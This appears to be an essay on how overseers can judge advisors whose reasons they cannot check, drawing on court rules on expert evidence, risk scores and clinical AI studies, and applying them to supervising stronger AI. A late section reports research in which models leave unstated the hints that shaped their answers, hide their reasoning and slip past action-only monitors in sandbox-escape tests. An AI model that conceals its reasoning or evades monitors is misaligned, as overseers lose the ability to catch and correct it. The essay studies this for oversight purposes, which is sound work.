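# Supervising advisors whose reasons cannot be checked: evidence from medicine and law, and its lessons for overseeing stronger AI

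## Relying on advice you cannot check

People often rely on advice from someone who knows more than they do. Patients take the drugs that a doctor prescribes, courts decide cases on the testimony of engineers and toxicologists, and governments approve machines that few of their officials could have designed. Philosophers call the difficulty of knowing which apparent expert to trust the "novice/expert problem". It also arises in law, under the rules on expert evidence, and in AI safety, when systems outperform the people who supervise them. Each setting has an advisor, the person or system that gives advice, and an overseer, the person or body that decides whether to follow it and answers for the result.

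A surgeon may tell a patient with back pain that she needs spinal surgery. The patient can ask questions and read about the operation, but she isn't trained to read spinal scans, so she cannot tell whether the surgeon read hers correctly.

Or suppose a regulator must decide whether hospitals may use a program that marks possible tumours on breast X-rays. Even if the manufacturer hands over the whole program, including the millions of numbers inside it, the regulator's engineers may be unable to work out why it marked one X-ray and not another.

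In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed a case in which a judge had faced this problem. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included a risk score, a number or category computed from recorded facts that predicts an outcome such as rearrest or illness. The score came from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that rates defendants from one to ten on three kinds of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment.

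Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the facts. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that went into the report and see the resulting scores, but not how the program calculated them. An expert witness for the defence testified that the judge did not know which state's population the program had compared Loomis with. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer had not designed the program for sentencing. The state supreme court nevertheless upheld the sentence 7–0. It ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor, and that reports to judges must carry warnings: the weights are secret, nobody has validated the program on a Wisconsin population, some studies suggest that it rates minority offenders too high, and such tools need constant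 readjustment as populations change. A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful with the score, but not whether to adjust it up or down, or by how much.

### Why the grounds stay out of reach

The reason people cannot check advice differs from case to case. A surgical patient lacks the training. Her surgeon could explain every step, and another surgeon would understand the explanation, but she could not tell whether the steps were sound.

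Nobody can put into words why the X-ray program reaches its conclusions. It is a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training on examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Human experts have a milder form of the same problem. A radiologist who has seen thousands of tumours may recognise the next one at a glance, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be only part of what led her to that judgement.

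Northpointe, by contrast, could state its grounds and withholds them.

Jenna Burrell made much the same distinctions for algorithms. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) summarises her work, opacity can be "illiterate" (only people with technical knowledge can understand the system), "intrinsic" (the system itself is obscure) or "intentional" (someone conceals how it works). People often confuse the three, although their remedies differ. An overseer who lacks training can hire someone who has it, and a legislature can order a company to disclose its formula. Neither measure helps much when nobody can state the grounds for the advice, and the overseer then has to rely on how often the advice turns out to be right.

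There can also be more than one obstacle at once. Even if Northpointe had published its weights, the judge would have needed a statistician to interpret them. The Wisconsin justices faced a similar problem when they discussed several studies of COMPAS, and added that they were "not in a position to evaluate" the reliability of the data.

### Right answers, wrong answers and answers nobody learns

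Measuring how often an advisor is right requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer to a case, known independently of the advisor. A biopsy can supply it for a mark on an X-ray. Researchers check risk scores against later arrests, which are a rougher guide because the police do not catch everyone and sometimes arrest the wrong person.

An advisor can report something that is absent (a false positive), as when the program marks a tumour in a healthy breast, or miss something that is present (a false negative). The two kinds of error usually affect different people, so a single accuracy figure can hide who is affected by each. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin discussed an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The analysis found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants,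 and that white defendants more often received a low rating that proved wrong. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

Some errors never come to light. If a judge imprisons someone who would have stayed out of trouble, no later event reveals the mistake. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality or necessity even after receiving it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, uses car repair to show how little a satisfied customer knows. If your new brake pads work well, you have evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but hardly any that the old ones needed replacing. Comparing notes with friends does not settle the question, because they drive differently and on other roads. To find out, you would need a large sample of drivers, assigned to mechanics at random. A patient whose back pain goes away after an operation has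 the same problem, because the pain might have gone away without it.

*Psychological Insights for Judging Expertise and Implications for Adversarial Legal Contexts*, a review of research on how people evaluate experts, draws a related distinction between "show-it" performances and "know-it" performances, which are less visible, measurable and immediate. An audience hears a pianist's wrong notes at once, but a jury has no comparable way to notice a forensic examiner's mistakes. The review proposes the distinction as a rough guide to when an expert's claims need more careful evaluation.

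### Is trust in experts blind?

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having any evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for believing it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the research, could not do it, cannot weigh the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Otherwise, Hardwig argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational.

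Relying on A makes B less independent. B can ask a second expert about A, as patients do when they ask their doctor to recommend a cardiologist, but this only lengthens the chain of trust, which has to end with someone who has the evidence. B can also raise objections, but only people with A's training can judge them. Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer, and that a patient faced with conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the illness and make her own diagnosis. He makes an important exception for signs that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These signs matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself and will discover the bias that way. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig describes this kind of trust as "at least partially blind".

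Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, objects that B does have evidence for the claim, because a good reason to think that A has good reasons is itself evidence. The disagreement is partly about the word "evidence", since Hardwig grants that B has evidence of A's competence. But it matters in practice, because if reasons to trust the surgeon count as evidence about the operation, the patient can have more or less of that evidence and can look for more.

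In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five sources of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, their standing with people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

*Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) describes a case, adapted from a dispute that reached the US Supreme Court, that shows what a juror could do with the list. An electrician who smokes heavily and has a family history of lung cancer blames his own cancer on PCBs, industrial chemicals used in transformers. Most scientists do not believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans. Two tenured professors of medicine, both nationally recognised experts on PCBs, find his claim plausible, citing experiments on mice and a new analysis of older human data.

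The juror cannot evaluate the mouse experiments herself. Goldman suggests that she can still notice if one side answers every objection and the other does not. This is some sign of greater expertise, though a well-coached witness can give the same impression. Credentials will not help her choose if the opposing doctors are equally eminent. Their interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. In a trial, however, both sides may have paid their witnesses.

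That leaves the weight of scientific opinion, which is against the electrician. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory that counting heads can mislead. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and the novice then learns that Y believes it too. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A second advisor's agreement is evidence that the first advisor is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Disciples who repeat whatever a guru says fail this condition, however many of them there are. As an invented example, suppose that half of all patients with a certain complaint need an operation, and that a surgeon recommends it to 80 per cent of those who need it and 20 per cent of those who do not. The surgeon's recommendation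 raises the chance that a patient needs the operation from 50 to 80 per cent. If a second, equally good surgeon independently recommends it too, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. If the second surgeon just signs what the first one wrote, it stays at 80 per cent. Most real pairs of advisors fall between these extremes because their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

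Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence about experts, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. A novice can conclude, without learning astronomy, that an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and can then extend some trust to the people whom the astronomer trains or recommends. Goldman admits that the method has limits. For example, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right.

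### The objection that it takes an expert to pick one

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones but denies that a novice can apply them well enough to settle a serious dispute. Practised debaters will outshine real experts who debate badly. Agreement among experts counts only if it is independent enough, but scientists rely on one another all the time, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they do so too much. Climate sceptics receive money from interested parties, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Even track records are disputed. Economists and epidemiologists, for example, still argue about what the Covid lockdowns achieved. Levy thinks a novice who judges such matters is at least as unreliable as a physicist who gives verdicts on virology. In his view, people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have, so someone who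 trusts the wrong institutions will check credentials just as carefully and end up with the wrong expert.

Martini (2015), in *The Paradox Of Proof And Scientific Expertise*, finds a similar circularity in American evidence law. From 1923, federal judges asked whether an expert's science was generally accepted in its field. Since a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, they have had to assess whether the expert's methods are reliable. Martini argues that under both tests the judge must consider the quality of the science, even though courts call experts because judges cannot assess it.

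Levy proposes improving the signals that reach novices rather than coaching them, so that the marks of trustworthiness go to people who are actually reliable. He cites commerce, where trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation partly replaced personal reputation once buyers and sellers no longer knew each other. Dillon would instead change the overseer, by giving the federal courts a permanent office of scientists with authority to decide scientific questions before trial, though someone would still have to choose those scientists.

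The objection seems strongest for the person Levy has in mind, a citizen following a public dispute who can only go by the signals others give. Many overseers have more power than that. A regulator can refuse to approve the X-ray program until the manufacturer has tested it on a thousand images with biopsy-confirmed answers. Levy remarks that where a track record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute, but that is less true of a new advisor whom nobody has tested. The regulator needs little expertise to read the result of such a test, but designing it takes a lot, since someone must choose the images and vouch for the biopsies. The regulator therefore still has to trust somebody, but on a narrower question that other specialists can check. A full answer to Levy would also need evidence that advisors who do well on such tests do well in ordinary work.

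### When the advisor is an AI system

Weak-to-strong oversight means people or models supervising an AI system that is more capable than they are at the task. It is one form of scalable oversight, the wider set of methods for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors in many areas. The blogger yondonfu argues in *Supervising unreliable experts* that companies have long faced the same problem with their own specialists. They handle it with reporting lines, peer review, exercises in which colleagues look for flaws in a plan, and reviews after the event. Managers who take part in these learn enough about the subject to ask better questions. The post offers no data, but researchers in medicine and law have compared expert judgements with known outcomes and recorded what overseers did with the advice.

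Hardwig argues that a layperson can defer to an expert because the expert belongs to a community whose members can catch each other's mistakes. The comparison with AI is weak on this point. If an AI system is better at a task than any human, its only peers are other AI systems, which may have similar training and the same blind spots. However, people overseeing AI can test it far more extensively, since they can run a program on ten thousand test cases that no surgeon would sit through. How far the human evidence applies to AI is partly an empirical question, which experiments with weak supervisors of strong models have begun to address.

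An overseer who cannot check an advisor's reasons can start with the explanation and credentials the advisor offers, although lay people often misjudge explanations. The overseer can then test the advisor. In a black-box study, the tester scores the advisor's answers against ground truth without examining how the advisor reached them. In a blind test, the tester slips a case into ordinary work without the advisor knowing it is a test. The overseer can also find out what the advisor gains from giving one answer rather than another, and watch for adversarial allegiance, the drift of an expert's opinion towards the side that hired the expert. A second opinion helps to the extent that the two advisors make different errors. Courts go further and hear opposing experts. AI researchers have built a similar set-up, called debate, in which a weaker judge hears two AI systems argue for opposite answers;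 in consultancy, the judge questions a single system. Eventually the overseer has to follow the advice or override it. If the advisor stays in use, someone has to keep checking the results, because an advisor that did well on last year's patients or defendants may do worse on next year's.

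## Judging an advisor by explanations and credentials

An overseer who has not tested an advisor can still ask for reasons and look at qualifications. American trial judges do this under formal rules when they decide which experts a jury may hear. Over the past century, those rules have required judges to do more and more of the assessment themselves.

### From general acceptance to Rule 702

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted the jury to hear about an early lie detector that relied on blood pressure. A federal appeals court refused because the technique had not gained general acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. A judge who follows *Frye* has to find out whether specialists accept a technique, but does not have to understand it. Some states still use this standard. Papers of the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) describe two recent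 state cases, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in which courts that follow *Frye* found nothing to show that AI-generated evidence had gained general acceptance.

Federal courts moved to a more demanding test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to check for themselves that an expert's method is reliable. It suggested they consider whether the expert's theory can be and has been tested, whether the work has been peer reviewed and published, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether any standards govern its use. General acceptance became one consideration among several. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to engineers and others whose expertise is technical but not strictly scientific.

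Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets out the requirements for expert testimony. A witness must first qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must then help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. An eminent toxicologist could qualify but fail other requirements, for instance by inferring from three patients that a solvent causes cancer.

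Some judges would once have admitted that testimony and let the jury decide whether three patients were enough. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), many courts had treated the requirements as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved. Since an amendment in 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the side offering the expert to persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The judge therefore has to decide whether three patients are enough before the jury hears the testimony.

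### Whether judges and jurors can do it

The best-known evidence on judges' scientific knowledge is *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), a telephone survey of a representative sample of 400 state court judges. The response rate was 71 per cent. The judges overwhelmingly supported the job that *Daubert* gave them, whichever test their own state used. But only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong, and only 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. The judges disagreed about which of the *Daubert* questions mattered most, though they tended to give general acceptance more weight.

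The survey is 25 years old, and it measured what judges could explain to a telephone interviewer. A judge with a real case has written arguments from both sides and time to read them, so weak answers in the survey need not mean bad rulings. Experiments test decisions more directly. Researchers write several versions of the same expert evidence, some sound and some flawed, and see whether people respond to the difference.

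Chorn and Kovera (2019) varied the reliability and validity of a psychological test used as evidence. Reliability is whether the test gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Neither had a detectable effect on the decisions of 111 judges, 95 attorneys or a group of mock jurors. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but a small effect would still be worrying, because a test that doesn't measure what it is supposed to is worthless as evidence.

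In an earlier experiment, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study in a workplace harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed studies as the sound one.

Jurors may do slightly better with the most obvious flaw. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a child abuse trial in which a defence expert described his own research on how suggestible witnesses are. Such research needs a control group to show how many mistakes children would make without leading questions. The participants rated the sound study above a version with no control group,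 but not above one in which the groups differed in some other way as well, or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have affected the results. Although they noticed the missing control group, it did not change their opinions of the child's credibility or of the police interview.

If people don't respond much to the quality of the reasoning, they may respond to the person giving it. In *Credibility in the Courtroom* (Brodsky et al., 2009), actors played expert witnesses at a murder sentencing in either a likeable or an unlikeable manner. Students acting as jurors found the likeable experts more trustworthy, but not more knowledgeable. Their choice of sentence did not depend on the expert's manner, which is mildly reassuring.

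A judge who doubts her own grasp of the science can appoint an independent expert under Rule 706. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019), a law review article, argues that judges often fail to do so because they overestimate their own abilities and do not see that they need advice. Opposing lawyers are another safeguard, since they have a strong incentive to point out flaws such as a missing control group. Most of these experiments left out this safeguard, so they probably understate how well a court does as a whole. But lawyers can only point out flaws that they or their own experts notice, and the attorneys in Chorn and Kovera's study paid no more attention to validity than the judges did.

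### Asking what the experts believe

In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), the law professor Edward Cheng argues that courts should stop trying to resolve scientific questions themselves, because *Daubert* gives judges and jurors a task that laypeople are not competent to perform. He would have them decide only what the relevant expert community believes. In the case of the electrician who blamed PCBs for his lung cancer, jurors would decide whether scientists in the field believe that PCBs cause the disease, rather than whether PCBs actually cause it.

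Cheng's rule goes further than *Frye*, which only determines whether the jury hears about a technique, because it changes the question the jury answers. The new question has the advantage that laypeople can investigate it. A juror who cannot assess an experiment on mice can still read a professional body's statement or learn the results of a survey of toxicologists. The rule also fits Hardwig's view that a rational layperson usually defers to experts, and judges may like it, since those in the 2001 survey already put weight on general acceptance.

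The rule's outcome depends heavily on who counts as part of the community. Fingerprint examiners may all trust fingerprint comparison while statisticians doubt it, so the choice of which group to ask nearly decides the case. Measured error rates would be better evidence than either group's opinion. Levy's objection to counting experts also applies, because an outsider can rarely tell how independent the experts' views are.

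Even a real consensus may not answer the question in dispute. Scientists might agree that a chemical can cause cancer but not on whether it caused a particular smoker's cancer. On new questions there may be no consensus. A court that relied on consensus would then rule against the first patients a drug injures, because researchers would not yet have noticed the pattern. A court using *Daubert* could in principle let such patients win on the strength of a good early study, but only if the judge could recognise that the study was good.

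So the proposal seems most attractive for questions that a field has studied for decades, and much less so for a new AI system, on which specialists may have no settled view, as the courts in *Puloka* and *Weber* found. If a system outperforms every specialist, some of its most valuable answers will also be ones that specialists reject, and an overseer who always sides with the specialists will reject them too.

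### Proposed Rule 707

Since 2023 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been working on how courts should screen AI evidence. Rule 702 already lets a judge examine an AI system that an expert used to reach an opinion, along with the rest of the expert's method. But suppose a police officer who does not know how a facial recognition program works runs a photograph through it and tells the jury that the program matched the photograph to the defendant. Because the officer is not testifying as an expert, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, and the program's conclusion could reach the jury with less scrutiny than a human examiner's would get.

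The committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) quotes the draft as covering "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if a witness offering the same conclusion would have to meet them.

In May 2026 the committee considered three ways of rewriting the draft. They differed over how much a human expert has to do:

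| Version | To get the evidence admitted | At trial |
|---|---|---|
| One | An expert must show the judge that the system is reliable | No expert required |
| Two | An expert must ordinarily do so; in exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof | No expert required |
| Three | An expert must show the judge that the system is reliable | An expert must testify and face cross-examination |

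Committee members preferred the second version. It replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and requires the side offering the evidence to give reasonable notice and, ordinarily, to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". The accompanying note lists examples of other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

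The note also lists questions a judge should consider. Did the training data adequately represent the population in the case? Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? Can the other side reproduce or audit the output, and have evaluators independent of the developer had access to the system? A judge could put most of these questions to the maker of the facial recognition program without understanding its code. For example, if the maker had tested the program only on sharp passport photographs and the police used a blurred frame from a security camera, the test results would be weak evidence that the match was correct.

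The note says that when nobody can explain a system, a judge should in most cases find that its reliability has not been established. It allows an exception if an expert can describe how the developers trained the system and validation studies show that it rarely errs. The committee compares this with experts who testify from experience, who must explain how their experience leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for an opinion. The judge thus mainly needs to hear why anyone should trust the system, and the expert may be unable to give the reasons for its particular answer. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the committee, on a similar point. Sullivan observed that there may be no witness who can explain how a machine learns, and that "this doesn't mean it's not reliable", although it does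 put the machine beyond the traditional *Daubert* analysis.

The third version would have given jurors a person to watch under cross-examination. That has some value, but less than when the witness formed the opinion herself. Lawyers can ask a doctor why she ruled out another diagnosis, but an engineer who testifies about a neural network can describe its training and test results and may know no more than the jury does about why the network matched this face. In its note, the committee acknowledges that the lack of cross-examination is a concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. It is unclear how much such a warning would help, and the same is true of the warnings that the Wisconsin court required after reviewing Loomis's sentence. Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence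 do not govern state courts and largely do not apply at sentencing.

### Why the rule stalled

The committee had received 59 written public comments on the first draft by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought that "machine-generated" could cover almost anything a computer produces. Others feared that a rule meant to restrict AI evidence would show lawyers how to get it admitted without an expert. Lawyers were also sceptical at a hearing in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

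The Justice Department and a federal public defender disagreed on a more basic question, whether the problem exists yet. The Department told the committee that it would prefer no rule. It said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. The defender replied that defenders were seeing such evidence now. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who is connected to whom. An expert would normally do that analysis, and she wanted the court to examine the tool as it would examine the expert.

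On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed that the new draft differed enough from the old one to need another round of public comment. It decided to postpone that round until technical experts and practising lawyers had discussed the draft at its autumn meeting, which Lexvisio (2026) dates to 15 October. The meeting was to consider whether the rule is needed and how to word it, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers.

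No version of Rule 707 is in force. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) explains that a draft that leaves the committee must still pass the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports protests from lawyers and judges.

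Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap differently. He points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). If a human bystander had told the officer the same thing, the rule against hearsay would generally keep it out. Bellin proposes extending that rule, with its many exceptions, to statements by AI systems. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin answers that the exceptions already give courts a well-developed way to sort statements they should admit from those they should exclude.

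### Explanations of AI advice in medicine

Doctors who use AI are better placed than jurors to judge an advisor, because they know the subject. An explanation ought to help them most, since they can compare it with what they would have looked for themselves. American law relies on this idea when it exempts some medical software from regulation partly because clinicians can review the basis of its advice.

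Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in *JAMA*. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. For some patients, the participants also saw an AI system's assessment, sometimes with an explanation, which was an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the assessment. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the assessments, for example by making the system favour pneumonia whenever the patient was old. In those cases the highlighting could have revealed the bias, because it fell on parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

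On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The changes from that level, in percentage points, were as follows:

| AI advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard system | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased system | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased advice, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The clinicians knew this kind of image well, and the evidence of bias was marked on it. One could object that the explanations were poor, because a highlighted patch shows which part of the image influenced the system but leaves the doctor to guess what it detected there. The participants were also answering an online survey, so no real patient was at risk.

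A later experiment suggests that a more specific explanation can make good advice more useful without protecting people from bad advice. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. The explanation either highlighted the relevant part of the X-ray or compared the case with earlier examples. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the highlighting were right about 93 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for those who saw the comparison. When the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of the answers were right with either form. The highlighting also made physicians quicker to go along with the system, whether or not it was correct. It therefore did not provide what an overseer most needs from an explanation, which is protection from bad advice.

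### When the advisor writes out its reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language that looks like a human explanation. An overseer can read it and look for mistakes or bad intentions. This works only if the text reflects what led to the answer, and a model can produce a plausible argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

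*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tests whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of what had prompted it. Both models are now old. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down, so the results are weaker evidence about problems so hard that a model has to work through them in writing.

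AI systems used to rely more on visible reasoning to solve hard problems. This was a reason for optimism, because the tasks that worry overseers most tend to be hard, but that reason is getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that the leading systems increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

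Wang and colleagues, in an OpenAI study called *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), looked for the source of the change. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers improve pretraining to make models more capable in general, so if the relationship holds, they may find it hard to build stronger models whose reasoning stays as visible as it is now.

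Overseers still have good reason to read the text. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing software. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. But the text is much better evidence against a model than in its favor. An overseer learns something important if a model writes that it intends to disable a safeguard. A sensible argument for an answer shows only that such an argument exists, and a more capable model can supply one for a wrong answer too.

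## Testing an advisor on cases with known answers

An overseer who learns little from an advisor's explanations and credentials can test the advisor on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. Many experts could not supply such a count from their ordinary work, because they may not learn when they are wrong. Judicature's *Up to the Courts* (2018) contrasts car mechanics, who know at once that they were wrong if they replace a fuel pump and the car still won't start, with forensic examiners, who may never find out that they matched a fingerprint to the wrong person.

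The same article recounts a 2008 hearing at which a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, asked a firearms examiner for his error rate. The examiner said it was zero, because every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction. But a conviction does not prove that his identification was correct, and his own testimony may have helped produce it.

### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, because its examiners had wrongly matched his fingerprint to one from the investigation of the Madrid train bombings. An FBI review committee then recommended testing how well examiners perform. That recommendation led to the first large black-box study of fingerprint comparison, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery et al., 2011).

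The researchers recruited 169 practising fingerprint examiners, most of them volunteers, with a median of ten years' experience. Each examiner looked at about 100 pairs of prints. One print in each pair was a latent print, the often faint or smudged mark that a finger leaves on an object. The other came from a known person and was usually clearer. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger (true pairs) and which came from different fingers (false pairs). To make the false pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for similar prints. Examiners could reject a latent print as having no value. Otherwise they compared the two prints and reported an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive comparison.

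The examiners made six wrong identifications in 4,083 comparisons of false pairs, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. They wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of the true pairs. About 85 per cent of examiners made at least one wrong exclusion, although 65 per cent said they did not know of any they had made since their training. Examiners with longer careers were not significantly more accurate. Certified examiners gave definite answers more often than uncertified ones, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. A long career is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for a judge deciding whether to let an examiner testify.

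The FBI's database grew from 580 million fingers at the time of the first study to 1.28 billion when researchers chose the prints for the second, according to *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), draft instructions from Noblis, the non-profit that worked with the FBI on both studies. Searching a larger database can turn up closer lookalikes, which might lead examiners to make more false identifications.

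In the second study, 156 examiners gave 14,224 answers (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons*). Of these, 2,830 were on true pairs and 11,394 on false pairs (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

| Examiner's answer | True pairs | False pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
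| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The researchers found no evidence that the larger database had led to more false identifications. But 0.2 per cent of 11,394 is about 23 answers, and one participant gave most of them. If the count was 23, that person made at least 12 wrong identifications on about 80 false pairs, a rate of about 15 per cent or more, while the other 155 examiners together had a rate of about 0.1 per cent or less. A defendant would want to know which kind of examiner handled the print in his case, which he cannot learn from the average. In 2004 an appeals court recommended that prosecutors present the error rates of individual witnesses, according to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022).

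Some other tests have produced much higher rates. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), part of a manual for American judges, describes a study by the Miami-Dade police in which the false positive rate was 4.2 per cent, or 0.7 per cent without 35 answers that may have been clerical errors. A panel of presidential science advisors thought it wrong to remove such answers afterwards. That seems right, since a clerical error in a real case would also name the wrong person. In another test, 125 fingerprint agencies compared two pairs of close lookalikes, and the false positive rates were 15.9 and 28.1 per cent. Two pairs are too few to represent casework, and these were not chosen at random. Still, because the rates vary so much, a court probably needs the error rate for prints about as difficult as the ones in its case, rather than an overall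 average.

### From an error rate to the chance of being right

A false positive rate of 0.2 per cent means that examiners identify 0.2 per cent of false pairs as matches. The share of identifications that are wrong can be different, because it also depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of true pairs among all the pairs examiners see.

Suppose that examiners look at 10,000 pairs and perform as they did in the second study. If half the pairs are true, the examiners correctly identify 62.6 per cent of 5,000 pairs, or 3,130, and wrongly identify 0.2 per cent of the other 5,000, or 10. An identification is then right about 99.7 per cent of the time. If only one pair in a hundred is true, they correctly identify about 63 of the 100 true pairs and wrongly identify about 20 of the 9,900 false ones. An identification is then right only about 76 per cent of the time, although the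 examiners are just as skilled as before. If a fraction p of the pairs is true, the general formula is

P(true pair | identification) = 0.626p / (0.626p + 0.002(1 − p)).

The base rate may be high when detectives already suspect someone for other reasons. It is much lower when a computer searches a database and lists the most similar prints, because at most one person on the list left the print. The FBI found Mayfield through such a search. Its examiners probably assumed that the person they wanted was among the top candidates, but the print belonged to another suspect, in Spain.

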